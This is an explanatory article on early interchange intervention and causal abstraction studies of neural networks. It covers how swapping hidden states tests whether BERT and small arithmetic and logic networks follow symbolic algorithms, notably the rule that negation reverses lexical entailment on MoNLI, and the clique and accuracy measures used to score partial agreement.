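# Early interchange intervention studies of natural language inference, arithmetic and equality networks

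## What were these studies testing, and how?

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a trained neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network followed a proposed algorithm. Between 2020 and 2022 a group centred at Stanford University, including Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard, developed the method to find out whether networks carry out simple symbolic procedures that a person could write down. The networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, added small numbers, or decided whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation.

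Such experiments are needed because a network's correct answers don't reveal how it computed them. An overview from the Stanford AI Lab starts with a network that takes three numbers and always returns their sum. A person would probably add the first two numbers and then add the third. The network could get the same answers that way, by adding the last two first, by combining all three in one step, or, if the inputs are single digits, by using something close to a lookup table for the 1,000 possible inputs.

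Anyone with a network's weights can retrace each multiplication it performs, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that we already have all the low-level causal facts about such a system. But a long list of weights and activations doesn't help a human reader understand the principles at work. Geiger and colleagues want a description at the level that the vision scientist David Marr called algorithmic, which lies between the machinery and the record of inputs and outputs.

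### Hidden states and BERT's grid of vectors

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new vector to the next layer. The vectors between input and output are the network's hidden states. A hidden state in a toy adding network may have three numbers, while one in a language model has many thousands.

Both of the group's studies of sentences used BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The Stanford group used the smaller of the two main versions, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. At every layer, each token's vector can take in information from all the other tokens, to its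 left and to its right.

The result is a grid of vectors with 12 rows, one for each layer, and a column for each token. Two short sentences totaling 20 tokens fill 240 cells. In these studies, the proposed location of a piece of information is usually one cell, such as the vector for a certain noun at the third layer. By that layer, the vector can also contain a good deal of information from the rest of the text.

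Two kinds of token in the grid do not correspond to words. A separator token, SEP, marks the end of each sentence, and a classification token, CLS, opens every input. When BERT classifies inputs, a small classifier converts the final vector in the CLS column into a score for each category. That vector is the classifier's only input, so information about the words can affect the answer only if it reaches the CLS column.

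BERT learns in two stages. In pre-training, it fills in masked words and predicts whether one passage follows another, using about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, researchers adjust all its weights on labelled examples of one task. Neither stage specifies where in the grid an intermediate result should be, so the group had to search for it.

### The task of judging entailment

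The task in the sentence studies is natural language inference (NLI), in which a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relation between them. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 such pairs, labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction. Their instructions to the people who wrote the sentences included the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true given that premise, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise, so the label is contradiction.

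Much of natural language inference depends on loose everyday knowledge, but some of it follows strict rules. For example, *dancing* entails *moving*, but *not moving* entails *not dancing*, so negation reverses the entailment. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) chose this rule because a very short program can apply it. The program works out the relation between two words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". A BERT model that labels every such sentence pair correctly might do what the program does or reach the same labels another way.

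### An algorithm as a causal model

To compare a program with a network, the group described both in the same terms. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that fixes its value given the values of others. For the sum of three numbers x, y and z, the model that matches the human procedure has these rules:

- S1 = x + y
- w = z
- S2 = S1 + w

The input variables are x, y and z, and the output is S2. On the way to the output, the algorithm computes two intermediate variables, S1 and w. S1 is the variable of interest, since w only carries the third number forward. A neural network can be described the same way, with its neurons as the variables and its weights determining the rules.

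A causal model also covers interventions. To intervene on a variable is to suspend its rule, set it to a chosen value, and let every other rule operate as before. If the input is (1, 2, 3) and someone sets S1 to 20, the output becomes 23. The formula x + y + z doesn't cover this case because it contains no S1 to set. An algorithm that first adds y and z would match ours on every ordinary input, but it has a different intermediate variable and so leads to different predictions about interventions. The experiments test those predictions.

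### One swap, step by step

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter takes a value from a run on one input, called the source input, forces it into a run on another, called the base input, and observes the output of the base run. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

The algorithm goes first. Left alone, it returns 6 for the base and 15 for the source, and in the source run S1 has the value 4 + 5 = 9. Now run the algorithm on the base again with S1 set to 9. The third number is still the base's own 3, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. In general, for a base (x, y, z) and a source (x′, y′, z′), the algorithm predicts

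x′ + y′ + z.

The same operation on the network requires a guess about where it keeps the partial sum. Call the proposed location L.

1. Run the network on the source (4, 5, 6) and record the state at L.
2. Run the network on the base (1, 2, 3), and overwrite the state at L with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and read the output.

If the output is 12, the network's output matches the algorithm's on this swap. An output of 6 would mean the replacement made no difference. An output of 15 would suggest that L carries the source's whole answer.

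Researchers don't need to know how the network encodes the number 9, because the source run supplies the encoding. The replacement is also a state that the network produces on some input, unlike the zeros or random noise that other methods insert. The combination can still be new. With 9 at L and 3 elsewhere, the network may be in a state that no single input would produce, which is part of what makes the test convincing. The procedure is the same for BERT, except that L is a cell of the grid and the output is a label.

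### Why one agreement is not enough

An output of 12 would be encouraging, but it would not show that L stores x + y, because with these numbers a location that stored x + z or y + z would also lead to 12. The Stanford AI Lab's overview uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which gives a different output for each of the three sums. The table lists the expected output after each swap.

| What L contributes to the output | Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
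|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 15 |

An alignment matches the algorithm's intermediate variables to locations in the network. Under a given alignment, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same output after matched swaps for *every* choice of base and source. With single-digit inputs, this means they must agree on a million ordered pairs for S1 alone, and the same must hold for w. The pairs are ordered because putting a state from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) is a different experiment from the reverse.

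The relation is demanding, but it leaves the network a good deal of freedom. The network can have connections everywhere even if the algorithm has only a few. The state at L may vary with z, though the algorithm's S1 does not, as long as nothing later in the network uses the difference, because causal abstraction concerns only how a state affects the output and ignores what else it contains.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues did not expect a large trained network to pass the test on every pair, so the studies report degrees of agreement. They give either the size of a set of examples within which all swaps succeed or the share of swaps that succeed.

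### Correct answers and readable states

A very small network shows how far correct answers can fall short of causal abstraction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, consider the logical operation AND, which returns true only if both of its inputs, p and q, are true. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, their network has two hidden neurons:

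- first neuron = 0.45p + 0.05q
- second neuron = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network answers "true" if the two neurons add up to more than 1. Their sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are correct.

The obvious algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then checks that both are true. Suppose we match p's variable to the first neuron and q's to the second. We then run the algorithm and the network on the base input (false, true), but replace the values of p's variable and the first neuron with those from the source input (true, false). Both of the algorithm's variables are now true, so it returns true. In the network, the first neuron has the value 0.45 from the source and the second has 0.5 from the base. These add up to 0.95, and the network outputs "false".

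The reason is in the weights. When both inputs are true, each neuron gets an extra 0.05 from the other's input, which the network needs to clear the threshold. Its neurons therefore mix p and q, which the algorithm keeps separate. Of the 32 possible swaps over the two variables, 6 give the wrong result, so agreement is 81.25%. One small adjustment of the weights, made by training on a swap, raises agreement to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two versions.

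Another kind of evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some piece of information, such as the relation between two words, from a network's hidden states. If a probe succeeds on fresh examples, the states carry that information in some form. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) object that the information may be there by coincidence, without the network using it, and that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the network has. The first objection is more serious here. Geiger, Lu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by constructing an adding network in which a probe reads a partial sum perfectly from a state that has no influence on the output. A probe can suggest where information is stored, but to learn whether the network relies on it, researchers have to change it and see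 what happens to the output.

### Forerunners and timeline

Researchers had changed networks' internal states before these studies. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states just after the subject of a sentence, which raised the model's accuracy in choosing a singular or plural verb from 78.1% to 85.4%. Vig and colleagues used a method closer to the interchange intervention. Working mainly with the language model GPT-2, they gave it a prompt about a nurse, set chosen components to the values they would have had if the prompt had said "man" instead, and measured how the odds of "he" against "she" changed.

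Such an experiment measures the size of a component's effect. The Stanford studies added an explicit algorithm and used it to predict a specific output for each swap in advance. Later researchers often call the operation on the network "activation patching". The 2025 *Causal Abstraction* paper treats activation patching and Vig and colleagues' method as cases of one theory.

The main studies are these:

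- 2020, MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues released a set of 2,678 NLI examples that turn on a single word substitution, with or without negation. Their paper defines the interchange intervention and applies it to BERT, while conceding that the method did not yet have a formal grounding.
- 2020, with a journal version in 2022, equality learning. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trained networks to judge sameness and tested their answers on objects absent from training. The hardest of the tasks, comparing two pairs, later became a test case for interchange interventions.
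- 2021, MQNLI and addition. Geiger and colleagues supplied the missing formal grounding from the existing theory of causal abstraction, with the three-number sum as their illustration. They then tested networks on MQNLI, a dataset of template-built sentences with two quantifiers (words like "every" and "no"), negation and modifiers.
- December 2021, with a conference version in 2022, interchange intervention training. Geiger and colleagues turned the test into a training method, which adjusts a network's weights until its outputs after a swap match the algorithm's.

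## How was partial agreement between a network and an algorithm measured?

A single swap with the wrong output is enough to rule out causal abstraction. On the 2,678 examples of MoNLI, the definition requires testing about 7.2 million ordered pairs at each proposed location. A network that matched the algorithm on all but one of these pairs would fail, as would a network unrelated to the algorithm. The Stanford group distinguished such cases by measuring the size of a set without failures (2020 and 2021) and the share of successful swaps (from December 2021).

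### Examples as nodes in a graph

*Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), an earlier version of the MoNLI paper, introduced the measure based on sets. Its algorithm has a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two words that differ between premise and hypothesis. This variable records whether the premise has the narrower word, as when *pugs* becomes *dogs* in the hypothesis, or the broader one, as when *trees* becomes *elms*. After any reversal for "not", the algorithm answers "entailment" or "neutral".

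Swapping this variable is predicted to leave the base's label unchanged if the base and source have the same word relation, and to flip it if they don't. For example, a base with "not" in which *trees* becomes *elms* has the label "entailment", since someone who is not looking at trees is not looking at elms. If the algorithm instead uses the relation from a source in which *pugs* becomes *dogs*, its answer changes to "neutral".

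Geiger and colleagues summarized millions of such results with a graph in which each example is a node. An edge joins two examples if the network gives the predicted label no matter which is the base and which is the source. A clique is a set of nodes in which an edge joins every pair.

A clique must have an edge between every pair of its examples. If edges join A to B and B to C, but not A to C, the algorithm describes the network on A and B, and on B and C, but not on all three together. In a clique of k examples, all k(k − 1) swaps between different members have succeeded. The largest clique in the 2020 study had 98 examples, so all 9,506 swaps between them succeeded. If those 98 were the only possible inputs, the algorithm would be a full causal abstraction of the network, so the agreement is partial only because it covers part of the data.

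### Searching for a large clique

Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every graph. Geiger and colleagues settled for a greedy procedure, one that makes the choice that looks best at each step and never goes back. It treats some edges as special, namely those between impactful pairs, for which the algorithm predicts that the swap changes the output. The procedure has a threshold α and runs as follows:

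1. Start with the whole graph.
2. Remove the node with the fewest impactful edges. Repeat until every remaining node has at least α of them.
3. Remove the node with the fewest edges of any kind. Repeat until an edge joins every remaining pair.
4. Do all this for values of α between 1 and 10, and keep the best result.

In the paper's appendix, step 2 ends when the node with the fewest impactful edges has "less than α" of them. This must be a mistake, because the pruning would then stop whenever there was something to prune.

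The procedure can miss the largest clique, so the sizes the group reported are lower bounds for the locations it examined. Step 2 also does not guarantee that the final clique contains an impactful pair. A node may start step 3 with α impactful edges and lose all those neighbours by the end, so the final clique still needs to be checked for such a pair.

### Why a clique needs impactful pairs

If the proposed location has no effect on the output and the network labels every MoNLI example correctly, the network gives the base's original label after any swap. The algorithm predicts this same label whenever the base and source have the same word relation. An edge therefore joins every such pair, and all the examples with a given relation form a clique.

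A location that does nothing would produce a clique of 1,339 examples, more than thirteen times the size of the best one in the study. The group made MoNLI by changing one word in a sentence and using the two versions in both orders, once with the original as premise and once as hypothesis. Each change therefore yields one example of each word relation, so each relation accounts for half of the 2,678 examples.

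A clique containing both relations is much harder to get. If it has *a* examples of one relation and *b* of the other, each of the *a* × *b* mixed pairs is impactful, and since the swap has to work in both directions, the label must flip 2*ab* times. In a clique of 98 with an even split, that comes to 2,401 pairs and 4,802 flips. Even if 97 of the examples had the same relation, there would be 97 impactful pairs and 194 flips. On MoNLI, then, requiring one impactful pair in a clique of size *k* guarantees at least *k* − 1 of them.

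Geiger and colleagues set the same minimum in their 2021 study of MQNLI, where it guarantees far less. The MoNLI variable has two values, and every change of value changes the label. In a longer algorithm, later steps can make a change irrelevant. For example, if q is false, then "p and q" is false whatever the value of p. Likewise, two MQNLI examples may have different values for a variable and still lead to the same label after a swap. A clique of 100 examples contains 4,950 pairs, and in principle it could count with only one impactful pair, even if the location had no effect in the other 4,949.

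The 2021 study also reported how often swaps succeed on impactful pairs alone, which helps to expose a location of this kind. It used only examples that the network already labelled correctly. This matters because a mistake can pass for a successful swap. If BERT wrongly answers "neutral" for an example whose correct label is entailment, and we insert a state from an example with the other word relation, the algorithm predicts that entailment will flip to neutral. BERT still answers "neutral", so the swap counts as an impactful success even though it had no effect. Two mislabelled examples with different relations could also share an edge at a location with no effect. Such mistakes can inflate a success rate, but on MoNLI they can't produce a large clique, because two mislabelled examples with the *same* relation would have no edge there.

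### Could large cliques arise by chance?

To put their cliques in context, Geiger and colleagues considered a random graph with 2,678 nodes in which each possible edge exists with probability one half, like the result of a coin flip. A set of k nodes has k(k − 1)/2 possible edges, and all of them must be present. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes from n, the expected number of cliques of size k is

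C(2678, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2).

The printed formula lacks the minus sign, and taken literally it would give a number with more than a hundred digits. The conclusion is still right. For k above 20, the expected number of cliques is below 10^−8, and at k = 21 it is about 10^−11.

If anything, the calculation overestimates how many cliques would arise by chance. It is meant to show what would happen if a swap randomized BERT's choice between two labels. An edge requires two successful swaps, so its probability would be one quarter, and the expected number of cliques of size 21 would fall to about 10^−74.

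The problem is the assumption that the edges are independent. A location with no effect gives a clique of 1,339, which would be almost impossible in the random graph, and it arises because the network does the same thing every time. Requiring an impactful pair rules out this case, but a location can have a strong and regular effect without storing the variable in question.

The final vector in BERT's CLS column is such a location. It is the classifier's only input, so replacing it copies the source's answer. In the 1,476 MoNLI examples where no negation affects the changed word, the word relation and the answer always match, so copying the answer has the same effect as copying the relation. If BERT labels all of these examples correctly, they form one clique, with 738 examples of each relation and more than half a million impactful pairs. Yet the location holds the final answer, while the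 algorithm's variable is supposed to hold the word relation used to compute it. Only pairs that combine an example with negation and one without can distinguish the two, because negation reverses which answer goes with each relation.

Similar examples also make the edges dependent on one another. If BERT treats two sentence pairs about dogs in much the same way, a third example that swaps successfully with one will probably swap successfully with the other. The 4,753 edges in a clique of 98 examples may therefore amount to far fewer independent tests.

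Geiger and colleagues called their cliques "conclusive evidence" that BERT represents the word relation on several subsets of MoNLI. The comparison with the random graph supports a narrower conclusion, that the swaps did not just change BERT's answers at random. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues made a more suitable comparison by measuring rival algorithms against the same networks. If successful swaps tend to cluster, that can help the rivals too, so clustering alone would not explain why one algorithm does clearly better.

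### Interchange intervention accuracy

The second measure is simpler. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), as Geiger and colleagues defined it in their paper on interchange intervention training, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With N possible inputs and one variable to test,

IIA = (number of ordered pairs on which the outputs match) / N².

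A network usually produces a score for each category, so researchers first convert the scores into a label, for instance by choosing the highest-scoring category. An IIA of 100% means that the algorithm, reduced to its inputs, its output and this one variable, is a causal abstraction of the network. There are usually too many pairs to test, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample. Being able to use a sample is a considerable advantage over the clique, which requires researchers to graph the results for all pairs in the set and then search the graph.

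The AND network is small enough to check completely. Its neurons, 0.45p + 0.05q for p and 0.05p + 0.5q for q, must add up to more than 1 for it to answer "true". Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs for each of the two variables, and these are the six swaps that fail:

| Variable swapped | Base (p, q) | Source (p, q) | Base's neuron + source's neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | (true, true) | (true, false) | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00 |
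| p | (false, true) | (true, true) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| p | (false, true) | (true, false) | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 |
| q | (true, true) | (false, true) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| q | (true, false) | (true, true) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 |
| q | (true, false) | (false, true) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |

In every row the algorithm returns "true" and the network "false". The two agree on the other 26 swaps, which gives the IIA of 81.25%. Four of the six failures are exactly at the threshold. If the rule had been "at least 1" instead of "more than 1", the network would have produced the same outputs for all ordinary inputs, and its IIA would have been 93.75%.

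The IIA of 81.25% is only 6.25 percentage points higher than a useless alignment would score. Just 8 of the 32 swaps are impactful, so if both locations had no effect, the network would still agree with the algorithm on the other 24, for an IIA of 75%. On the 8 impactful swaps, the actual network is right only on the 4 where the answer should change from true to false. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an inert location, which depends on the task. For a network that labels all of MoNLI correctly, that score is 50%.

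Geiger and colleagues wrote that perfect IIA is rare in complex networks, but that the higher the IIA, the more justified we are in reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for comparing alignments on one set of swaps, but IIA doesn't show which inputs that reasoning is justified for.

### Where the two measures come apart

Four imaginary networks could all label all of MoNLI correctly and have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 50%, yet each respond differently to swaps at the proposed location.

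| Effect of a swap | IIA | Success on impactful pairs | Largest clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted within a balanced set of 1,894 examples, wrong for all other pairs | 50% | 50% | 1,894 |
| None | 50% | 0% | 1,339, with no impactful pairs |
| Copies the source's whole answer | 51% | 51% | 1,476 |
| Gives a random label | 50% | 50% | About 10 |

In the top row, the algorithm perfectly describes the network on about 71% of the examples, but IIA counts pairs, and only about half of all pairs have both members in that set. This network therefore has the same average as one whose answers are random, although their clique sizes are very different. The success rate on impactful pairs identifies the location that does nothing, but neither that rate nor the clique size shows that the third location holds the answer. Seeing that requires checking which examples are in the clique and noticing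 that negation affects all of them or none.

Clique size can also understate how well an algorithm describes a network, because one failed swap removes an edge. If a network agreed with the algorithm on 99% of MoNLI swaps and its failures fell at random, its largest clique would have only about 300 of the 2,678 examples, and a greedy search would probably find a smaller one. Most people would say that the algorithm describes this network very well, but of the two measures, only IIA reflects that.

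Even in the AND network, where 81.25% of swaps succeed, the largest clique for either variable contains only two of the four possible inputs, because the only edges connect (false, false) to each of the other three. The only clique with an impactful pair consists of (true, true) and (false, false). In both of these inputs p and q are equal, so the network's mixing of the two does no harm.

Researchers can inspect the inputs in a clique for shared words or sentence structure, and propose a reason why the algorithm holds for them. But the search picks these inputs because their swaps succeed, so researchers can't tell from the clique alone whether a new example will belong to it. To find out, they would have to describe the set in advance and test the description on new examples. Later work on networks that do addition also allows for an algorithm that may hold on only some inputs, and combines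 several algorithms, each for its own part of the input space.

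## Does BERT reverse word relations under negation?

The clique of 98 examples comes from the MoNLI study, in which Geiger and colleagues looked inside BERT for the rule that "not" reverses entailment. In most simple sentences, replacing a word with a broader one, such as *dancing* with *moving*, keeps a true sentence true. These contexts are called upward monotone. The word "not" creates a downward monotone context, where the replacement must be narrower instead.

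In 2019, *Can Neural Networks Understand Monotonicity Reasoning?*, by Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, tested leading NLI models on a new monotonicity dataset. The models scored under 55% and had particular trouble with downward contexts. Errors on such a broad test can have many causes. For example, a network may lack the information that flowers are plants, or it may have that information but mishandle "not". MoNLI helps separate these causes because each example's label depends only on one pair of words and whether "not" applies to them.

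### Building MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues took their sentences from SNLI, a corpus collected by Bowman's group. They picked a sentence at random, chose a noun in it, and looked for a substitute in WordNet, a database that links English words to broader and narrower ones. They accepted a substitute only if it occurred in SNLI's training data and left the sentence grammatical and coherent. They did this by hand, dropping examples that sounded unnatural and correcting mistakes in the original sentences. Their released files also record how far apart the noun and its substitute are in WordNet.

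One of the sentences was "The three children are not holding plants." WordNet lists *flowers* as a kind of plant, so the edited version is "The three children are not holding flowers." The pair gives two examples:

- With *plants* in the premise and *flowers* in the hypothesis, the label is entailment, since children who hold no plants hold no flowers.
- With *flowers* in the premise and *plants* in the hypothesis, the label is neutral, since the children might be holding ferns.

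Removing "not" from both sentences would swap the two labels. MoNLI has 1,202 examples in which "not" applies to the substituted word and 1,476 in which no negation affects it. Half the examples in each group are entailments, so guessing would score about 50%.

SNLI was deliberately chosen as the source because its training data already contains these words and this style of sentence. If a network trained on SNLI fails on MoNLI, unfamiliar vocabulary or style is therefore an unlikely cause.

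### Reliable errors on negated sentences

The group trained four networks on SNLI. The simplest, CBOW, adds the vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order. BiLSTM reads each sentence word by word in both directions, and ESIM also matches words between the premise and the hypothesis. These three started from GloVe, a ready-made set of word vectors, while BERT had its own pre-training. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent before and after the group fine-tuned it on some of the negated examples.

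| Network | SNLI, before | MoNLI without "not", before | MoNLI with "not", before | SNLI, after | MoNLI with "not", held-out words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT was right on 94.4% of the examples without negation and 2.2% of those with it. A network with no information about the words would score about 50% on both, while a program that ignored "not" would score 100% and 0%. BERT's scores are close to the program's, so it must have had the word relations largely right and used them as if "not" were absent.

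SNLI has few examples from which BERT could learn to reverse word relations under negation. Potts notes in a course notebook that the corpus consists entirely of image captions, which seldom describe what isn't in the picture. Only 38 of its examples have negation in both sentences. Geiger and colleagues therefore added MNLI, a corpus from more varied sources with about 18,000 such examples, roughly 4% of its total. The results were nearly identical. Adding more examples with negation was evidently not enough, perhaps because few of them required the network to reverse a relation between words.

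Tan and Blanco (2026) reproduced the failure in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. They trained the larger version of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa on SNLI, then tested them on 200 of the negated examples. Each model got 12 right (6.0%). They also tested two small Llama models without training them on the task. These scored 43.5% and 48.5%, which is close to chance, whereas BERT was consistently wrong.

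### Training on some words and testing on others

To find out whether the networks could learn the rule, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned them on 1,002 negated examples and tested them on the other 200. A random split would have been too easy, because a network could memorise that *plants* followed by *flowers*, with "not", means entailment. It could then label the same pair correctly in another sentence without computing how the words are related.

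The group therefore split the examples into training and test sets so that no substituted word appeared in both. The training words included *person*, *instrument* and *food*, and the test words included *dog*, *building* and *ball*. Most of the networks' scores on examples without negation suggest that they had already learned the relations between the test words. The fine-tuning examples paired "not" with other words in the same relations. To pass the test, the networks had to apply the reversal to words that had not appeared under negation in fine-tuning.

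All four networks passed, but only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI, scoring 90.5% there and 90.0% on the held-out words. For each network, the group tried different amounts of fine-tuning and different training settings, then reported the version with the best average on the two tests. Choosing by test scores inflates the reported figures slightly, but this can hardly explain a rise from 2.2% to 90.0%. A bigger limitation is the narrow choice of test words. The examples listed under *dog* and *building* make up 152 of the 200, so the results are much stronger evidence about those two families of words than about English nouns in general.

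Splitting the data by words does not block another shortcut. Every fine-tuning and test example contained "not", so a network could pass by reversing *all* word relations, with or without negation. A shortcut like this may partly explain ESIM's fall from 87.9% to 56.9% on SNLI. BERT's steady SNLI score is evidence against it, but testing the fine-tuned network on the MoNLI examples without negation would be a direct check. The published results table does not include that score.

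To show where the information about words came from, the group also fine-tuned BERT and ESIM on the negated examples without first training them on SNLI, and then again without any pre-training.

| Network | Pre-trained, no SNLI | No pre-training, no SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 98.0 | 35.5 |
| BERT | 96.7 | 62.3 |

SNLI is unnecessary, but pre-training is essential. This makes sense because the split keeps the test words out of the fine-tuning data. A network that starts from random weights cannot have learned that a poodle is a dog, so it has no relation to reverse. Pre-training supplies the relations, and about a thousand examples are then enough to teach the reversal.

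Without pre-training, BERT still scores 62.3%, which is higher than it should be. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to statistical artifacts, accidental patterns in the sentences that reveal some of the labels. The pre-trained BERT could have used these patterns too, so its 90.0% may not be entirely due to the rule.

Geiger and colleagues considered even a clear pass on the test to be weak evidence about what happens inside a network. For example, CBOW scored 95.5% on the held-out words, higher than BERT, without any information about word order.

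### INFER and the variable lexrel

The group looked inside BERT for a short program it called INFER. The program has one intermediate variable, lexrel, which is the word relation before any reversal.

For *plants* and *flowers*, lexrel records that the premise has the broader word. Without negation, the label is "neutral", but with "not", INFER reverses the relation and the label becomes "entailment". INFER labels all of MoNLI correctly because it is nearly the same procedure the group used to make the dataset.

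INFER would do badly on other sentences. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) extended the negated half of MoNLI with sentences in which a "not" applies to something other than the swapped word, or in which two negations cancel out. "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse" contains a "not", but falling off a racehorse still entails falling off a horse. INFER would wrongly reverse this relation.

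She and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on MoNLI and several general NLI datasets. It scored 100% when a single negation applied to the substituted word, and 87.5% when the only negation applied to something else. When two negations applied to the word and cancelled out, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", it scored 8.9%. These scores fit a rule that reverses the relation whenever at least one negation applies to the word. On MoNLI, this rule gives the same answers as INFER. DeBERTa is a different network from the one in the 2020 study, but its scores illustrate why agreement with INFER on MoNLI doesn't establish which rule a network follows on other examples.

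### What the probes could read

If BERT follows INFER, some part of it should store lexrel, and later layers should use the stored value. The group searched only three columns of BERT's grid, the one above the CLS token and the two above the substituted words. With 12 layers, this gives 36 candidate locations.

At each location, Geiger and colleagues first trained one probe to recover lexrel and another to recover INFER's final answer. Because a probe can succeed by memorising its examples, they also trained control probes on the same vectors with randomly assigned labels. They report each probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy minus the control's. A control should be right about half the time by guessing alone, so selectivity here should reach at most about 50 points.

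The probes recovered the word relation, lexrel, with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of the 36 locations, all except the CLS vectors at layers 1 and 2. They recovered the final answer at 32 locations, all except the CLS vectors at layers 1 to 4. So the probes could recover lexrel but not the answer from the CLS vectors at layers 3 and 4. Geiger and colleagues took this as a possible sign that these two vectors hold lexrel before BERT uses it to compute the answer.

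The probes could decode both the word relation and the answer above both substituted words at every layer, including the first. They ruled out only two of the 36 locations. BERT can't depend on all of these copies in the way that INFER depends on lexrel, and the probes can't show which copies matter.

### Seven million swaps at one location

After trying some interchange interventions at all 36 locations, the group chose the layer-3 vector above the substituted word in the hypothesis. They then ran an intervention there for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples, about 7 million.

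Suppose the base example has the premise "not holding plants" and the hypothesis "not holding flowers", while the source example has *pugs* in the premise and *dogs* in the hypothesis. The intervention replaces the vector above *flowers* with the vector above *dogs*. INFER predicts that the answer for the base example will change from "entailment" to "neutral".

This is a severe test because the vector above *dogs* at layer 3 probably still contains a good deal of information about dogs, and the swap puts all of it into a sentence pair about children and plants. The prediction holds only if the later layers respond to the relation and the other information doesn't affect the answer. Swaps between examples with similar words should be easier, because less of the other information changes.

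The greedy search found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, all much larger than random edges would be expected to produce. The largest contains only 13 of the 69 distinct hyponyms in MoNLI. A hyponym is a narrower word, but the paper's appendix lists *person*, *food* and *anything* as hyponyms, so the count seems to refer to the broader word of each pair. The appendix lists 33 such words for the negated examples alone. A random draw of 98 of those examples would include about 24 of the words, far more than the 13 in the largest clique.

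Geiger and colleagues concluded that the clique reflects "a coherent semantic space" and isn't a random sample of MoNLI. That is reasonable, but it is consistent with two accounts. BERT may represent the word relation in a way that works for certain families of nouns. Or swaps among those nouns may succeed because their vectors are similar in other ways, in which case the clique is weaker evidence for a general variable. The researchers did not describe the family in advance and test it on new examples, so we can't tell from the clique alone which account is right.

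### How much is "partially"?

The paper's title says that such networks "partially embed" theories of lexical entailment and negation. "Partially" means that BERT matches INFER on only some inputs, not that it carries out one of INFER's steps and leaves out another.

The largest clique contains 98 of the 2,678 examples, or under 4%. The four cliques together contain 245 examples, or about 9%, but this total is misleading because the result does not show that a vector from one clique has the predicted effect in another. The largest clique accounts for 9,506 of some 7.2 million swaps, or about 0.13%. Many of the remaining swaps may also have succeeded, but the paper does not give the overall success rate, which would have been useful.

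Only swaps between an example with negation and one without can separate lexrel from BERT's final answer, so the strength of the evidence also depends on which examples the largest clique contains. The paper's picture of the clique shows the substituted words but not which sentences have "not". The layer-3 vector is far from the output, so it is unlikely to hold a finished answer, but the probes could read the answer there as well. Without a count of negated and unnegated examples, the clique is evidence that BERT uses something closely tied to the word relation, but weaker evidence that BERT reverses that relation under "not", which is the more interesting part of INFER.

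Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, which studied two newer language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, on sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA." Their variable records whether two statements about the same event agree in being affirmative or negative. When they swapped a learned part of a vector, the models gave the predicted answer in more than 99% of tests. But they point out that when the events match, this variable is indistinguishable from a decision between "true" and "false". They added controls to rule out simpler explanations, including swaps in which copying the source's label would give the wrong answer.

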